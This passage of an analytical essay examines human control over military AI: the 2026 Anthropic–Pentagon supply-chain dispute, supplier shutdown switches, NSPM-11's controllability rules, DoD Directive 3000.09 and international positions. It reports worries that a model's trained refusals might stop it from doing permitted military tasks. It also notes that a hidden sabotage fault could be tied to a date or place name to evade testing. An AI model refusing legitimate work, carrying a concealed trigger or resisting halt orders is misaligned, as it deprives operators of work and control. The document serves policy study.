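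The Air Force could use DASH to test how well such measures work. Organisers could mix a known number of flawed plans in with the good ones, run the exercise at the speed of a real operation and count how many flawed plans the officers reject. They could also order the staff to switch a tool off halfway through and time how long they take to recover. The headline figures so far cover how quickly the tools make plans and how good the plans are, so a buyer can't tell from them how reliably officers would catch a bad plan before approving it.

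## Whether the company that supplies the AI may hold a switch

A company outside the armed forces may also have a say in what officers' software will do. Some military AI now comes from firms that sell mainly to civilians and set rules for how customers may use their products. In 2026 one of these firms, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, fought the Pentagon in court over whether it could hold a military customer to such rules.

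### From a contract to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic let the military use Claude in ways that ordinary customers couldn't, including for offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

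In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It thought existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in surveillance, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a lawful-use clause.

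Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Michael later told the court that in a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. If so, the command system would have depended on a phone call to the company in those cases. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the two limits.

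The two sides also disagree about an Anthropic executive's remark to a software vendor questioning the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic didn't object to that use. The D.C. Circuit majority gave the episode more weight, writing in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that it left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed.

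On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if he refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that some uses were beyond what AI could safely do. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

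The Pentagon then gave its staff 180 days to remove the software. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic saw a contradiction in having to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while other contractors were banned from using it. But a commander can distrust a tool and still need time to replace it, especially if the staff can no longer do the work by hand.

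### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that define the term differently. An older procurement law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its function. Anthropic challenged the first designation in California and the second in Washington.

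On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the older law was aimed at covert acts such as hacking, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which Lin found hard to reconcile with calling the company a threat. Her ruling blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic, but it left the Pentagon free to choose its AI suppliers.

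On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. He held that such training counts as manipulation even if the supplier means well. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

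The majority also rejected the claim that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its opinions. According to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still awarded it a contract and tried to expand the relationship. The Pentagon acted only when the negotiations broke down.

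Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the law to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not to apply to an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. According to MeriTalk, she wrote that under the ruling a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

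Henderson's worry about the law's reach is serious, because every supplier decides how its product works. The majority's best argument is that a commander whose system fails in battle is in the same trouble whatever the supplier's motives were. But it matters whether the supplier disclosed the restriction. A buyer can test for a limit it knows about or buy a second product to cover the gap, but it can't do either for sabotage it hasn't discovered.

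On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government asked the court on 18 November to refuse, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. For now, Lin's injunction remains in force, but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude under the 2018 law.

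### Shutdown, modification and refusal

A supplier's "veto" over military software could mean any of three powers. The supplier could remotely shut down a system that is already in service, modify how it behaves without the customer's approval, or train the model to refuse certain requests.

Michael's memo in support of the designation warned mainly that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch", according to *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026). The company gave evidence in California that a Claude model doesn't change once it is on a military system, and that Anthropic can't see what users ask the model, alter it or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before use. In the California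 case, the government offered no evidence against this and stopped relying on Michael's claim.

A supplier could still hide something in the next version. At the hearing in Washington, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If a new model has a fault that appears once in every 10,000 requests, testers who try 1,000 requests have about a 90% chance of missing it. They would need to try about 30,000 to cut that chance to 5%. A saboteur could make the fault even harder to find by tying it to a date or place name that no tester would think to try.

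Testing can't completely rule out tampering, but this is true of every supplier's models. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models, and said it had lost trust in Anthropic. Trust matters when tests can't settle the question, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to interfere with military operations or planned to.

Trained refusals are different, because Anthropic agrees that it builds them in. It trains Claude to refuse to help anyone make biological or nuclear weapons, for instance, and to follow a set of written principles. The majority reasoned that a company able to enforce its contract terms through training might do so, and that a "critical defense system" that relied on Claude might then "fail to engage" as expected. Military Times quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down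 unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

This is a reasonable fear. If a model helping to identify incoming missiles declined to classify one because the request resembled something its training had taught it to avoid, the ship's crew might die. The best-documented refusals are much milder. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Waiting for the supplier to fix a refusal may be acceptable in a health agency but not during a missile attack. The military, however, had its own version of Claude, and Lin found that Anthropic couldn't technically enforce its two contractual limits on that version.

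| Supplier's power | Anthropic's power over Claude on military systems | What a buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Remote shutdown | None, on the evidence in California | Run its own copy on computers it controls |
| Unapproved modification | None over a model in service, but it trains the next one | Test each new version and decide when to adopt it |
| Trained refusals | It could train them in before delivery | Test the model on realistic missions and keep an alternative ready |

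The Pentagon complained that Claude might refuse to act, and nobody in the case asked for a system that would resist orders to stop. Some of the restrictions that a supplier trains into a model could even help a commander keep control of it, such as a rule that it never interfere with its operator's orders to halt.

### Whose judgment of reliability should count

Anthropic argued that AI isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company based its proposals on its research into how its models fail, and wasn't trying to second-guess military operations. Even rare errors add up at the pace of a modern war. If a system had chosen all 13,000 American targets in the Iran war and been right 99.9% of the time, 13 strikes would have been mistakes. A Pentagon official could fairly reply that people make mistakes too, and that the Pentagon should compare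 the system's error rate with theirs.

The Pentagon also knows things that its supplier doesn't, such as what the mission requires and what will happen if nobody fires. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the government's case by arguing that decisions about war must remain with officials who answer to the President and the public. A supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

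That is a strong argument against letting a company intervene during an operation. It is weaker against a limit that both sides accepted before the work began, because the officials who signed the contract were accountable too. They may regret the limit if a war turns out differently than they expected, but they can negotiate or buy from someone else, which a crew under fire cannot do.

### Starlink in Ukraine

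The Ukrainian military has depended on a supplier that can switch off its service. Ukrainian forces began relying on Starlink, a satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. That September, Ukrainian sea drones on their way to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in Crimea, lost their connection. Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk had told engineers to turn off coverage near the coast. Isaacson later corrected this, saying that coverage there had never been on and that Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to extend it.

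In July 2025 Reuters reported a more direct use of the switch, citing people familiar with the order. Musk had reportedly told engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine, including Kherson, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in late September 2022, and troops reportedly lost communications as they advanced. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, and whether Musk cut off a service already in use remains disputed, but he has acknowledged refusing to extend coverage to Crimea.

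The same power has also helped Ukraine. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian defence ministry began blocking terminals that weren't on an approved list, which cut off Russian units that were using the network without permission. A supplier's switch can therefore help a customer who has a say in when the supplier uses it.

Ukraine was far more vulnerable to its supplier, SpaceX, than the Pentagon was to Anthropic. Starlink depends on satellites that SpaceX operates, whereas the Pentagon can keep a copy of a language model in its own headquarters. In 2023 the Pentagon began buying Starlink service for Ukraine under a contract that obliged SpaceX to provide it. But a contract can't restore a lost signal in the middle of an attack, so troops also need another means of communication.

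### The assurance clause of NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026, while both lawsuits were pending, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Section 2(c) requires them to ensure that all AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". They must also ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system their people depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

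The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. Section 2(c) therefore calls for systems that are both resilient and controllable, like the test missile that accepts only encrypted self-destruct commands. It doesn't support building a system that nobody can stop. But the definition never mentions shutdown, so a developer might claim to meet it with a system whose operators could adjust its settings but couldn't halt it quickly.

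The memorandum lists companies alongside adversaries, so it treats a supplier's attempt to disable a system much like an enemy's. The wording does not make clear whether the government could agree to an exception. If "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" applies only to modifying a system, a supplier is forbidden to have any means of disabling it. If the phrase applies to the whole list, a supplier could keep an emergency switch that worked only with the government's consent.

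The memorandum lets agencies use "contractual clauses or other means" to achieve this. A contract can forbid a company from using its switch, but the company still has it. Running the software on government computers removes the switch. That works for a model like Claude, but a contract may be the only protection for a service like Starlink.

It is also unclear whether the memorandum bars refusals trained into a model. A restriction that the Pentagon knew about and accepted before delivery isn't an unapproved modification, but a refusal during a mission could count as preventing the system's use. The memorandum also requires steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, so an agency might demand the means to retrain the model.

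As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, but they may grant exceptions of up to a year. The exceptions allow the government to keep using a supplier it needs, even if it objects to that supplier's conduct.

### Where the two requirements could collide

A supplier may discover a dangerous fault that its customer hasn't noticed. Suppose a company learns on a Saturday night that its model sometimes mistakes genuine halt orders for forgeries. The company has no switch, and it can't correct the model without approval. If approval takes two days, and the model makes 500 decisions a day, 1% of them faulty, it will make ten faulty decisions before the fix is approved. The obvious solution is for the company to warn an officer who is always on duty and can halt the model at once.

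Letting the supplier shut down the system too would provide a backup, but it would also create another switch for an enemy to steal. Suppose each holder of a switch has a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency and a 1% chance each year of losing the codes to an enemy, independently of the others. Adding the supplier as a second holder would cut the chance that no holder can be reached from 10% to 1%, but raise the yearly chance that an enemy gets a working code from 1% to about 2%.

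| Who can halt the system | Nobody can halt it in an emergency | An enemy can halt it |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 1% |
| Either of two holders | 1% | About 2% |
| Two holders acting together | 19% | 0.01% |

The government could get the same benefit by giving the spare switch to another of its own officers, without giving the supplier power over its operations. The supplier therefore has a case for holding a switch only if it would notice something that the government wouldn't.

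A supplier shut out of a military network can see little of how its model behaves there. Anthropic can't see what military users ask Claude, so only the Pentagon can detect the model misbehaving on its network. The memorandum's definition of controllability requires this kind of monitoring, but some officials in the Government Accountability Office's survey didn't know whether their projects would have it. Keeping the supplier out could therefore leave nobody monitoring a system that no company can disable.

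Robustness could also conflict with control. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, including those the system wasn't designed for. Suppose a developer trains a targeting tool for open desert and the army then uses it in a city. A robust tool would keep producing targets, but a cautious commander might want it to stop and ask for help. The memorandum doesn't say whether robustness or control should take priority, but it orders an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which could specify this.

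Protection against unapproved changes can also obstruct a commander. An agency might lock a model so that it accepts changes only with a cryptographic signature from Washington. That would prevent both the supplier and the enemy from altering it. But a unit in the field that found a fault could not correct it, even though its commander had the authority to do so.

The best way to reduce this conflict is to separate halting a system from modifying it. The unit's commander could halt the model at any time without anyone else's approval, while changes to the model would still need a signature. After a halt, the unit would have to work without the model until a corrected version arrived, which could take weeks if the supplier had to train a new one. The memorandum's order to bring in models from several suppliers would help if the unit had already practised with another model.

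## How human control is written into directives, doctrine and international texts

NSPM-11 calls for controllable AI but doesn't specify what engineers should build. For American weapons, those requirements come mainly from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. The Pentagon's staff must follow a directive, but it isn't a law, and the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

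The central requirement of the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Engineers can't build or test a weapon against so general a phrase, so most of the directive tries to turn it into duties for particular people. The department's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* gives the directive's purpose as minimising failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or things that commanders didn't intend to attack.

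### One weapon's route through the directive

Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches a valley and attacks any rocket launcher of a certain model. An operator will have chosen a class of targets but not the particular launcher, so the drone counts as an autonomous weapon. Three officials have to approve it before formal development starts: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

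The directive requires them to verify seven things, including that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate judgment. They must also verify that the drone will finish its attack within the intended time and area and, if it can't, will break off or request input from an operator. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, that there is a plan for realistic tests, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.

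The designers then have to build controls that a trained operator can readily understand. The display must show which actions the operator performs and which the drone performs, and report the drone's status. The operator also needs clear procedures for switching functions on and off, which is the directive's most explicit requirement for an off switch. But the directive doesn't specify how quickly the drone must respond, or from how far away. A contractor could argue that a switch on the launch rail is enough, although it would be useless once the drone had taken off.

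Testers have to try the drone in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". They repeat cybersecurity tests, and they test again after software changes to make sure that safety features still work. To test a halt order, they need a standard for how quickly and reliably the drone must obey. If the Army required it to obey a valid order within two seconds at least 999 times in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that it met the standard. The directive sets no such standard. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering and the chief digital and AI officer to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for the department's ethical principles on AI, so the standard would have to come from them or from the Army's own specification.

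Before the drone enters service, it must pass a second senior review, in which the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research. The Army must now have demonstrated, rather than promised, that the controls and training allow appropriate human judgment and that engineers can reprogram the drone fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. It must also have people monitoring for changes in the drone's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

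Commanders then have to use the drone as it was tested and approved. If officials approved it for attacking rocket launchers in open country, a commander can't send it to hunt pickup trucks in a city without a new review, because the target and environment would have changed substantially. Whoever authorises an attack must also take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war.

This process would probably catch a drone that ignored halt orders in tests. But officials could still approve a drone that nobody can contact after launch if they judged that its time and area limits gave commanders enough control.

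### Weapons that skip the senior review

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the two senior reviews but must still meet the directive's other requirements. The first is semi-autonomous weapons, which are exempt because an operator selects their targets. The second is supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and the third is supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Both of these may fire by themselves only at objects, such as incoming missiles. The fourth is weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

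The exemption from senior review for defensive weapons fits the Phalanx gun. It also gives developers a reason to include a halt button, because an automatic gun can avoid months of review only if its operator can stop it, even when it has malfunctioned.

The directive doesn't apply at all to systems that aren't weapons, so it doesn't cover Maven, even though Maven proposes targets. It also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, which is a large gap because software that copies itself between computers may be harder for its owner to recall than any drone.

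The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". As the directive is worded, a waiver lifts only the reviews, so the weapon would still need an interface with procedures for deactivation, but three senior officials would no longer check that it had one. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon has to notify Congress of any waiver, tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, and report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

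### Why the directive does not require a human in the loop

In June 2026, a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require a person to approve every target. If it did, no autonomous weapon could pass the senior reviews, and the reviews would serve no purpose.

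The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment over the use of force means that people decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, even if they don't control it manually. A colonel who studies the valley, checks for villages and sends the drone in for an hour has exercised judgment in this sense, although she never sees the launcher the drone destroys.

If the official meant "the loop" to include the colonel's decision, then nearly every weapon has a human in the loop, including one that nobody can call back. Most people who hear the phrase probably imagine an officer looking at a screen and approving the shot.

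The difference also matters to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. If the directive already required a person to approve each target, Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare would have ruled out very little that the Pentagon could otherwise do. The Pentagon would still have objected to a company setting the limit.

American forces may be more cautious in practice than the directive requires. According to Just Security's reading, the directive doesn't currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and Just Security knows of no report that the United States has deployed one. But the Pentagon hasn't said so directly, and senior officials haven't publicly confirmed whether the country has developed such weapons. They have said the United States may be compelled to develop them if its competitors do.

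### The governable principle

The Pentagon's 2020 principles are that its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department defines a governable system as one that does what its designers intended and can detect and avoid unintended consequences. People must also be able "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The 2023 directive repeats all five principles and applies them to AI in weapons.

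The last three words of that requirement limit it. Suppose a ceasefire begins while the drone is searching the valley. The commander's orders have changed, but the drone is still behaving as intended, so the principle doesn't clearly require that anybody be able to stop it. The directive's rule about procedures for deactivation fills some of this gap, since it applies whether or not the weapon is behaving as intended.

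The principle is also in some tension with the directive's definitions. Under the directive, autonomous weapons include, but aren't limited to, those whose operators can override them, so it allows for weapons that no operator can override. The department could reconcile the two by treating a built-in time limit as a form of disengagement, or by reading "deployed systems" to mean a whole type of drone, which it could ground after a fault. Neither reading would help a commander recall one drone in flight.

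The principle still seems to be in effect. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service treated the directive's commitment to the principles as current, and in October government auditors were still comparing AI projects with a related 2021 memo. But NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon to update the directive, and the update could drop or reword the principle.

### The American changes of 2026

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June, or until about 3 September. The Pentagon appears not to have published a revised directive by early December, though it could have finished one and told only the defence committees.

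Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June asking what the update to the directive would consider. He told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions to kill makes it easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who helped draft the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He said it was written to adapt to new technology and that he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. But he said Congress could make a difference by putting the central role of human decisions about force into law.

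The Senate's draft of the 2027 defence authorisation bill, as it stood in June before reaching the Senate floor, would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. It would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety tests. According to NOTUS, however, the draft doesn't explain what the human judgment would consist of, so it would turn the directive's phrase into law without clarifying it.

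The Joint Staff made a bolder change in April, when it approved a new edition of its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures by which American forces decide what to attack. It didn't announce the change, but Bloomberg obtained the document in June, and NDTV republished Bloomberg's report. In a new chapter on the future, the Joint Staff describes today's practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. It envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI may require American forces to adopt "completely autonomous systems".

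This is the clearest sign so far that American planners expect to move people from approving attacks to watching them. It also puts the argument from rivalry in an official document. But the chapter is a forecast, and it doesn't exempt any weapon from the directive. American joint doctrine is authoritative, but commanders can depart from it in unusual circumstances, so it has less force than an order. The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, says that automation doesn't replace human thinking, and keeps commanders responsible for what happens in their areas.

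The word "monitoring" is a weakness in the new vision, because someone who monitors a system may only be able to watch it. Under the directive's definition, the operator of a supervised weapon must be able to end an engagement. The Joint Staff could remove the doubt by adopting the directive's term. The doctrine may already use that term elsewhere, but outsiders can't check because it isn't public.

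In response, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. That statement and the doctrine could both be true, since the statement is about the present and the doctrine is about the future. But having a person approve targets hasn't prevented serious mistakes. During the Iran war, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The targeting data was allegedly out of date. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that an algorithm reportedly identified the target and that human oversight failed to catch the error.

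### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command will test how widely the directive applies. Hegseth announced the command in September, and a memo of 30 November set its timetable (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command ready for its first operations by 1 October. It wants Congress to give the command powers like those of an armed service, including the power to buy equipment. If Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo.

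The command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, and to win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The mission statement doesn't mention human control. Mission statements don't usually repeat general rules, and the directive applies to every part of the department, so the omission isn't evidence of a plan to abandon human control.

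The revision could close a gap in the directive, though. The directive gives the duty to design controllable weapons to the military departments, the defence agencies and the commander of US Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment. If the new command gets similar buying powers, it would make sense to add its commander to that list. Otherwise the command could buy thousands of drones while someone else formally held the detailed duties of design and testing.

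### Britain and NATO

British policy combines the campaigners' standard with a phrase much like the American one. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) says that the policy is grounded in "meaningful human control", exercised "through context-appropriate human involvement". The first phrase sounds stricter than the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the second makes the amount of involvement depend on the circumstances.

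In JSP 936, "must" means an action is compulsory and "should" means it is good practice. The cover note calls the document in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. It tells teams that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply. JSP 936 also does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems. The ministry reasons that whether a system complies depends on how it works, so developers could modify almost any concept until people had meaningful control over it.

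The policy behind JSP 936 is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious Safe and Responsible* (2022). It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" for any weapon that finds, chooses and attacks targets. People may provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by limiting how it operates. The second option is close to Wood's view that limits set beforehand can be enough. A British drone with a strict boundary and time limit might therefore comply even if nobody could call it back.

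In May 2026 Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that it must be possible to remove the human from the process when necessary, because Britain's adversaries won't accept the same constraints. in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that he also said this was consistent with existing policy. But Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) says officials were considering whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets, and if Carns was right, no such requirement existed. Lawyers quoted in the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* partly support him, saying that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions.

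A minister and the press read the policy very differently, which supports its critics. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* calls the wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness" and says that nobody can know how it will work in practice. Computer Weekly reports that when a House of Lords committee urged the government to proceed with caution, the government replied that caution was already embedded throughout its approach.

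Britain began reviewing its regulations for uncrewed and autonomous systems in February 2026, and JSP 936 was due for review by November. The government of the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, has signed agreements on military AI with Ukraine and the United States. Cole and Wilkinson want it to make testing mandatory. They also report fears in Westminster of a foreign "kill switch", because Britain depends on American technology. Rules about human involvement don't address that fear, because an ally who switched off a British system would be a human exercising control, though without authority.

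NATO has no common rule on autonomous weapons, and its members set their own. But in 2021 they agreed six principles for the responsible use of AI, which they kept when they revised the alliance's AI strategy in 2024. One of the six, governability, is modelled on the American principle. It calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines, and for the ability to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are political commitments with no penalty for breaking them. Semafor reports that several NATO countries are debating whether to relax their constraints on autonomous weapons.

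### China and Russia

China's definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon includes the inability to shut it down. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, China listed five features of lethal autonomous weapons: they are lethal, they act without human control throughout their task, nobody can terminate them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that can exceed human expectations. A 2022 Chinese paper called weapons with these features unacceptable, and others acceptable if they stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time.

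On the usual reading of the Chinese position, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five features. A Chinese company could therefore add a halt button to a drone that hunts people by itself, and the drone would no longer fit the definition. This makes the position a very weak limit on autonomy. It is more explicit about shutdown than the American directive, though, because a weapon must be stoppable at any time to be acceptable, whether or not something has gone wrong.

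Russia accepts that people should control autonomous weapons but insists that each country should choose how. In papers for the UN talks in the early 2020s, it argued that existing law was enough and opposed a new treaty. It also said that a weapon's control system should let a human operator, or a higher-level control system, intervene to change how the weapon works, including by deactivating it. The higher-level system could be another machine, so the Russian wording might allow a network that can switch off any of its drones but that no person can switch off.

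Russian practice gives more reason for doubt than the wording does. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U drone as able to attack without an operator. Cole and Wilkinson report that in July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. The drone's owners may have been able to recall it while its link worked, so the case is more relevant to human approval of attacks than to resisting shutdown.

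The two countries' papers are some evidence of what their governments see as defensible. A government that wanted to keep open the option of weapons its own officers couldn't stop would have had no need to volunteer these statements. But the papers aren't binding, and outsiders can't inspect the weapons to check what either government says about them.

### Thirteen years of talks at the UN

Countries discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Informal meetings of experts began in 2014, and a formal group of government experts took over in 2017. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

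In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 the experts agreed that, where necessary, countries should limit the types of target a system can attack and how long, where and on what scale it operates, and should train its operators. These more practical measures resemble the limits that Wood recommends and the time and area rule in the American directive, but none of them is a means of halting a system.

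Outside the convention, the US State Department issued a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. It calls for safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour, but it isn't binding.

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has recommended a treaty banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or designed to target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on their use, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate them in time. Few proposals in the UN debate are as explicit about stopping a weapon. It would be hard to apply to a drone that had lost its communications link, because its operator could no longer supervise it.

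News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the experts agreed on elements of a possible agreement before the convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026, but left open whether the agreement should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. In October, a General Assembly committee had approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, with the support of 163 states.

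Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference begin negotiating binding rules. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks to obstruct tougher limits. Ukraine supported or would have accepted a protocol, even though it has more reason than most countries to want autonomous drones.

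The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross called the compromise a missed opportunity.

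The parties have agreed to draft an instrument, after more than a decade of discussing whether to. But the countries that opposed binding rules in November can block them again in 2028, and armed forces will have bought many more autonomous weapons by then. In the meantime, the existing laws of war apply to those weapons. They require an attacker to cancel an attack when it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one, which is an argument for keeping the means to do so.

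### The texts side by side

In the table, "approval" means a person must agree to each attack, and "supervision" means a person must be able to watch and intervene. "Judgment" means people must make decisions about the weapon's use, but they need not agree to each attack or be able to watch and intervene.

| Text | Is it binding? | What it asks of people | Does it demand a means of deactivation? |
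|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes, on Pentagon staff, though officials can waive the senior reviews | Judgment; supervision for automatic defences that skip senior review | Yes, procedures to switch functions off, with no set speed or range |
| US governable principle (2020) | Yes, for AI in weapons, through the directive | Judgment | Yes, for systems that show unintended behaviour |
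| US joint targeting doctrine (2026) | Commanders should normally follow it | Approval now; monitoring in future | Unknown, because the text isn't public |
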